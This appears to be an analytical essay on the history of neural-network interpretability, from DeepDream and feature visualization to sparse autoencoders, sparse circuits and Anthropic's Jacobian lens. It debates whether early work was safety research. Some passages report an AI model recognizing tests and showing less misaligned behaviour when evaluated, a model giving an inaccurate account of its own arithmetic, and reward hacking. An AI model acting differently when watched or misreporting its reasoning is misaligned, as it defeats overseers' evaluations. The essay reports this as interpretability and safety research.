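Superposition was a more serious problem in language models, and Olah chose to work on it first. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), published by Anthropic, describes his group's research as laying foundations and leaves scale as a later challenge. Sparse autoencoders became the main tool, and by 2024 researchers were using them on leading models.

Researchers found features that people could recognize, some of them surprising. One kind responds to whether the model can recall facts about the person or thing being discussed. When researchers artificially strengthened it, the model made up facts about unfamiliar things, and when they changed it the other way, the model answered "I don't know" to simple questions. Other researchers found that models plan ahead. Anthropic's researchers also traced how a model adds two numbers and found that the model's explanation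 of its method had little to do with what it had done.

Such results loosely fit the curve, since models much stronger than InceptionV1 still have recognizable concepts. They are weak evidence for a rise, because researchers report the features they can interpret, and nobody has counted the rest in a comparable way across models. They also don't meet Goh's standard, because an autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the model performs worse when the reconstruction replaces the originals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this error was significant and showed "no signs of going away".

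### Google DeepMind changes its aim

That post announced that the team would no longer pursue complete reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team would instead work on problems that matter for safety and judge its methods by objective tests on current models.

Its reasons included superposition, reconstruction error and self-repair. In self-repair, other parts of a model may compensate when researchers switch one part off, so the experiment does not show what that part did. A full account of a modern model would also have to cover long passages of reasoning, tool use and actions over many steps, whereas Olah's examples from 2019 involved a single pass through a network.

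The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better once researchers knew what they wanted to study.

Its leading example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers used a simple method to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a readable version of the whole model, and sparse autoencoders had not given them a better direction.

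This is some of the best evidence that partial understanding of a strong model can already help with safety, which is a weaker claim than Olah's. The team said that full understanding seemed far away and was one bet among several, but did not say it was impossible. A long-time sceptic of the field, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

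### Small models that people can read

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself, not his team. He proposed a stricter test than Goh's. Researchers would write an explanation of when each feature fires, use the explanations to predict the activations, replace the real activations with the predictions, and see whether the network still worked. He admitted that every existing method scored "precisely zero" on the strongest tests anyone had devised, and took this as a reason to work up through weaker ones. The scores also mean that six years after the Linux comparison, nobody had come close to achieving the original goal for a capable model.

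One reader objected that the goal was unattainable because a model contains too much detail for one person to keep in mind. The reader added that even answering a single question perfectly requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong.

Gao's own approach was to train models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

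One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. With made-up numbers, two opening brackets in 10 tokens (words or symbols) give an average of 0.2, which is above a cut-off of 0.15, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should get it wrong. The researchers predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and then observed it. Lengthening the list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

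This is the strongest support yet for the readable-code claim, because the researchers read an algorithm from the weights and used it to predict a mistake. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. A circuit can substitute for the model only on its own task. Gao and colleagues could not keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and thought such models were unlikely ever to match the best ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes "a long path" to understanding the company's most powerful models.

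The experiments partly support Olah's explanation of the dip. When the researchers made a model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and easier to interpret, as he would have expected from extra capacity. When they kept the size fixed and allowed more nonzero weights, capability rose and interpretability fell. So capability alone does not determine how interpretable a model is. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds support by reporting that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in an ordinary language model.

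In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tried something like the test Dai had suggested in 2019 on a toy network of 100 neurons. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Dai's network could easily have more parameters than these, since two fully connected layers of 50 neurons have 2,500 weights between them. ARC concludes that the field is not close to fully understanding even the *AlgZoo* models, in its demanding sense, and that understanding a few hundred parameters should be "pretty easy" before anyone can hope to understand billions. The Clarity team went straight to larger networks, which may have been a reasonable way to look for useful discoveries but skipped the easiest test of the readable-code claim.

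### Words a model has not said

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their method starts from the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and measures how a small change in them would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. It averages these effects over a thousand texts:

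$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same or a later position. If $w_k$ is the set of weights that turns the final activations into a score for word $k$, then, leaving out a normalization step, the score for that word is

$$s_k = w_k \cdot J_\ell h_\ell$$

The highest-scoring words give a readable summary of the activations. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens because the matrix inside the brackets is called a Jacobian. They call the combinations of activations it picks out the J-space.

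Suppose a model has to complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". "France" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens can find it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced an intermediate concept like this with another, the model's answer often changed to match. In a safety test, a model read fabricated search results, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", which the model did not necessarily write. An auditor would learn from these words that the model had recognized an attempt to manipulate it.

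Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda found the evidence for a kind of working memory convincing. He and two junior researchers had reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with published weights, so the results do not depend on one company's system. He expected the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important concepts and raise many false alarms. He wrote that it finds the variables a model uses but shows little about how the model computes them.

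The study does not support the readable-code claim, because a list of variables is not a program. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache also say that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations, and Anthropic reports that most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar, does not involve it.

The study's bearing on the curve is less clear. It found that a very capable model reasons partly with concepts like "France", as Olah and Rohin Shah expected. But the lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary. If the model also had concepts that no person has a word for, the lens would miss them or describe them with the nearest familiar words. The study therefore shows that strong models have many human concepts, but it cannot show how few alien ones they have. It is still impressive as partial understanding, because it gives auditors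 an easy way to look for thoughts a model has not expressed.

### What survived from the image work

The method of optimizing pictures from noise did not carry over to language models, and none of the main language-model results described here relies on it or on activation atlases. The method changes pixels in small steps along a gradient. Text can't be changed this way because it is made of discrete words, and a program cannot make the word "cat" slightly more like "car". Researchers mostly look at the real texts that activate a feature. These are the counterpart of the photographs that, in 2020, helped people more than optimized pictures did.

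Attribution carried over in a new form. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplied each activation by its gradient to estimate its effect on a label. The Jacobian lens computes a similar score for words by multiplying each activation by its average effect on a word and adding up the results. The difference is the averaging, which picks out what an activation usually means rather than what it did in one case.

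The idea of letting an algorithm choose the units also lasted. The 2018 article split one photograph's activations into a few groups with no negative values. Sparse autoencoders do something similar but learn a single set of features for all inputs, which removes the main limitation of those groups. Model diffing, which the Clarity team was developing in 2019, has become a way to study what training changes. Researchers supervised by Google DeepMind compared a model trained to reason step by step with its version before that training. Much of the difference was in when the models stopped to reconsider. The earlier version could already backtrack reasonably well, and using the trained model to time its backtracking recovered a substantial part of the missing performance.

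The most durable habit has been to test an interpretation by predicting how a network will respond to a change, then making the change and checking. Researchers did this when they pasted a baseball next to a whale to change an image's label, lengthened a Python list to confuse a bracket counter, and swapped one country for another inside Claude.

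## Was the early work safety research or basic science?

Anthropic now looks inside its models before it releases them, which can make the first visualizations look like the start of a safety programme. In a 2021 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that Olah had spent about eight years helping to solve the alignment problem, which would put the start in 2013, two years before DeepDream. Olah did not challenge the description and talked about how little he thought anyone knew about the problem.

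Safety research here means work done to stop AI from causing harm. Basic science means work done to understand something, whether or not anyone has a use for it. Which label fits can depend on what the researchers wanted, the reasons they gave in print, or what people later did with the results. The printed reasons are the easiest to check because they have dates.

### Forks, dumbbells and giant posters

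In June 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues began their post by remarking that people understood surprisingly little about why some networks worked and others did not. They used the example of a fork to explain why their pictures were useful. A network should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its size, colour and orientation don't matter. Engineers train the network on examples and hope it learns this, and a picture of what the network takes a fork to be is one way to check. The pictures of dumbbells failed this kind of check because they had arms attached. The team described such cases as "training mishaps" that visualization could help correct.

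According to the post's conclusion, the techniques helped people understand how networks classify images, improve network design, and check what a network had learned. It also raised the possibility that artists might use neural networks to remix visual ideas, and that the pictures could reveal something about the roots of creativity.

Improving and checking networks are engineering aims, so this is not quite basic science. Checking what a network has learned is also close to what Olah later called auditing. But the post mentions no harm that a check might prevent. A classifier that expects every dumbbell to come with an arm is mistaken but harmless, and the team did not discuss the same kind of fault in a medical scanner or a car.

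At least one colleague was enthusiastic for other reasons. In a comment under the post by Mordvintsev and colleagues, Vincent Vanhoucke called the work "the most fun we've had in the office in a while" and mentioned that they had turned some of the images into giant posters. He also found it deeply interesting, but he had never understood why people singled out neural networks as black boxes, because any model complex enough for a real task is opaque. Someone with that view could admire the pictures without thinking that they addressed a danger. (One blog comment is thin evidence of what a whole team thought.)

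### "A growing sense"

The Distill article *Feature Visualization*, published in November 2017, opens with "a growing sense that neural networks need to be interpretable to humans". Its introduction describes the interpretability field as a response to these concerns, but does not explain whose concerns they were or what might go wrong. It then moves straight to the practical problem of making good pictures.

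Two later passages come close to discussing safety. In one, about finding varied examples of what a neuron detects, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noted that methods based on sorting photographs might separate the examples more naturally but be less helpful for understanding how a model will behave on different data. Behaviour on unfamiliar data is a standard safety concern, though they did not describe it as one.

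The other passage is about adversarial examples, already a known way to fool a network. The article describes them as interesting but treats them mainly as noise to remove so that the pictures would show how models work in real life. This was a sensible choice for an article about method, but researchers whose main worry was safety would probably have said more about inputs that make a network fail.

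Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* is lighter in tone and does not mention safety. The company asks whether readers have ever wondered what goes on inside neural networks, and ends with the hope that other researchers will apply the techniques.

The public case for visualization changed four months later, when *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ended by briefly connecting interpretability to aligned AI. In late 2019, Hubinger remarked in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah's thoughts on how interpretability could help with safety had not really been recorded before.

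The arguments in the main visualization texts suggest that the work of 2015 to 2017 was an attempt to understand networks and make them work better. This conclusion would change if one of the authors had argued in a talk or article from those years that visualization could prevent harm. One text from 2016 provides partial evidence of this kind.

### A citation in June 2016

Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper he had written with researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. He wanted to base concerns about AI on real machine-learning research, because most earlier discussion had been hypothetical. The post describes five problems, most of them with the example of a cleaning robot:

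- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers a mess with something it can't see through.
- **Scalable oversight:** it needs people's judgment but cannot keep interrupting them to ask for it.
- **Safe exploration:** it may try out new ways of mopping, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** what it learned on a factory floor may not be safe in an office.

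Olah said these issues were minor then but would matter for future systems. The post does not mention interpretability, but a network that has only seen dumbbells with arms attached is a good small example of the last problem.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions transparency in a survey of related work near the end, listing it with privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy as topics connected to its main subject, accidents. It describes transparency as the question of how to understand what complicated systems are doing. The works it cites include Olah's *Visualizing Representations*, the 2015 post on Inceptionism, and a method Nguyen and colleagues had just published for making pictures with a learned generator. The paper calls research on these topics urgent and promising, and predicts fruitful overlap with work on accidents.

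By June 2016, Olah had co-authored a text that treated DeepDream and related techniques as relevant to safety, so he did not first make that connection in 2018 or 2019.

It does not show much more than that. The connection is a single line in a list, with no account of how pictures of neurons would prevent an accident. Any of the authors could have added it. It also describes work that was already a year old, so it says nothing about why anyone had done that work. And if Olah already saw visualization as a major safety tool, the discussion of oversight would have been a natural place to say so. (It would be unfair to make too much of this, since a paper with several authors can leave out what one of them cares about most.)

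### What Olah wanted

Most evidence about Olah's motives comes from his later recollections. He told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he had spent part of his Thiel Fellowship designing 3D printers. Then, just as neural networks were taking off, he joined a seminar in Toronto run by Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on them.

Olah already knew people who would become important in AI safety. Through his friend Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, he had dinner in 2012 or 2013 with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who was later at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky told him that the 3D-printing plan did not seem valuable but would help him develop useful skills. When Wiblin asked whether Karnofsky had also encouraged him to go into machine learning, Olah said no, and that he had been excited about it "for other reasons". He was drawn to neural networks because they could do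 things nobody knew how to program, and because nobody knew what was happening inside them.

Olah also remembered being drawn to DeepDream by a mystery, with the scientific use coming later. Mordvintsev had found the first results and given a talk about them, and Olah was so excited that he dropped his other projects. He spent hours trying different layers and discovered that the method also worked for whole classes. Looking back, he thought the team had not understood what it had found, like someone who notices that a distorted piece of glass magnifies parts of an object before anyone has built a microscope.

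He emphasizes safety more when he describes his motives in the present tense. In the same 2021 interview, he said that he cared about understanding networks "for safety reasons" and also because he simply wanted to know. In the companion interview, he told 80,000 Hours that unknown safety problems nobody would think to test for were a big part of his motivation. One of his examples was a language model that in some sense knows the right answer but gives a different one. That worry was about the models of 2021 and could not have come from InceptionV1, so his safety reasons, at least in this form, may be newer than the early work.

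In 2021, he had reason to emphasize safety because he had just helped found a company focused on AI safety and was speaking on a podcast about the world's most pressing problems. That makes his statement that curiosity came first more credible.

In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah wrote that aesthetics probably motivated him more than optimism. By optimism he meant confidence that the research would succeed, so the remark shows little about how much he worried about AI, though out of context it can sound like an admission that safety was secondary.

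In a talk published in 2023, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah explained how the research might contribute to safety, then said that what he found "actually most emotionally motivating" was his belief that networks are full of beautiful structure. He had also described wanting understanding apart from safety two years earlier, when he told 80,000 Hours that he found it sad to imagine a future in which AI was safe but people no longer understood the world around them.

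His account of leaving Google supports the same conclusion. He told 80,000 Hours that he had developed an unusual vision of interpretability research, and wanted to build a group around it and share results publicly as they came in. His managers agreed that Google was probably not the best place for this. He did not mention safety when describing the decision.

### How much silence proves

Safety could still have been important to Olah in 2017, since he may have had the motive without mentioning it. He certainly had it and left it out in Google's March 2018 announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. He also recalled that when he tried to discuss effective altruism with colleagues at Google Brain, they were "just confused by me". (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI.) But he had written about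 safety on Google's research blog in 2016, so the subject was not forbidden there.

A rough calculation gives a sense of how little silence proves. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that safety was or was not one of Olah's main motives. Suppose also that with such a motive he would leave safety out of four research announcements in five, and without it he would always leave it out. After one silent announcement, the chance that he had the motive falls from 50% to

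$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 1}\approx 44\%$$

Three announcements that don't mention safety would lower the probability to 34% if they were independent. The same habits of academic and corporate writing shaped all three, so they probably were not independent, and the real drop should be smaller.

Most likely, curiosity came first and would have been reason enough for the work, and Olah had begun to connect it with safety by mid-2016. It is unclear whether safety influenced what he chose to study in 2016 and 2017. Internal documents could settle this, such as project proposals at Google Brain, letters between Olah and Amodei, drafts of "Concrete Problems" showing who added the citations, or the plans for OpenAI's Clarity team. A 2016 proposal that justified feature visualization as a tool for overseeing advanced AI would be strong evidence of an early safety motive.

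Open Philanthropy's public record of its 2017 grant for the Distill prize explains why the funder made the grant but not why Olah did his research, so it does not settle whether the early work was safety research or basic science.

The people who did the early work probably never shared a single intention, so Olah's motives should not be taken as everyone's. Mordvintsev made the original discovery, and none of the texts from 2015 to 2017 gives a safety reason for his work, or for Tyka's or Schubert's. Olah warned in 2019 that people around Distill did not all share his views on safety. Google and OpenAI also presented the activation atlases differently that year, though the same people had made them.

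### What people did with the pictures

The first uses of feature visualization had little to do with safety. DeepDream became an art form, and Olah mostly remembered emails from psychologists asking why the images resembled psychedelic experiences. In its announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google offered the Lucid library for making "more artistic DeepDream images" as well as for research.

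The more lasting scientific use was in the work on circuits. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers often examined the weights in a network's first layer but almost never those in deeper layers. First-layer weights connect to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so anyone can tell what they act on. A weight in the middle of the network connects two neurons, so a person can't interpret it without knowing what those neurons detect.

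Feature visualizations helped by giving neurons something like names. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the visualizations to variable names in a computer program, and the weights to its code. A picture of a car is easier to work with than the label "4c447". Once the neurons in the previous layer have pictures too, a person can see that the car detector responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah added that a picture is only suggestive, and that being confident about a neuron requires investigating it in other ways. OpenAI put such pictures on a public website, Microscope, where researchers could look up the neurons of standard image networks.

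This work led indirectly towards today's safety research. The pictures also revealed polysemantic neurons, and explaining those led Olah's group to superposition. Anthropic has since inspected new models with sparse autoencoders, which were designed to address superposition. Photographs did better than the pictures in the 2020 tests, and could probably have provided many of the names as well.

Even in 2023, Olah described the safety payoff as a distant goal. He said in the same talk that researchers would ideally be able to state that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. To support this, they would have to show that none of the model's features takes part in deliberately doing it, which means finding every feature, including any that fire only very rarely. He called the goal "kind of crazy" and said the field was nowhere near it.

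Judged by how it was used, the early work was basic science that safety researchers later built on. A stronger claim would need a case in which an optimized picture led a developer to fix or hold back a model that people were about to rely on. The best candidates are the baseball and noodle examples in the activation atlases, but those flaws were in a research model that was already about five years old.
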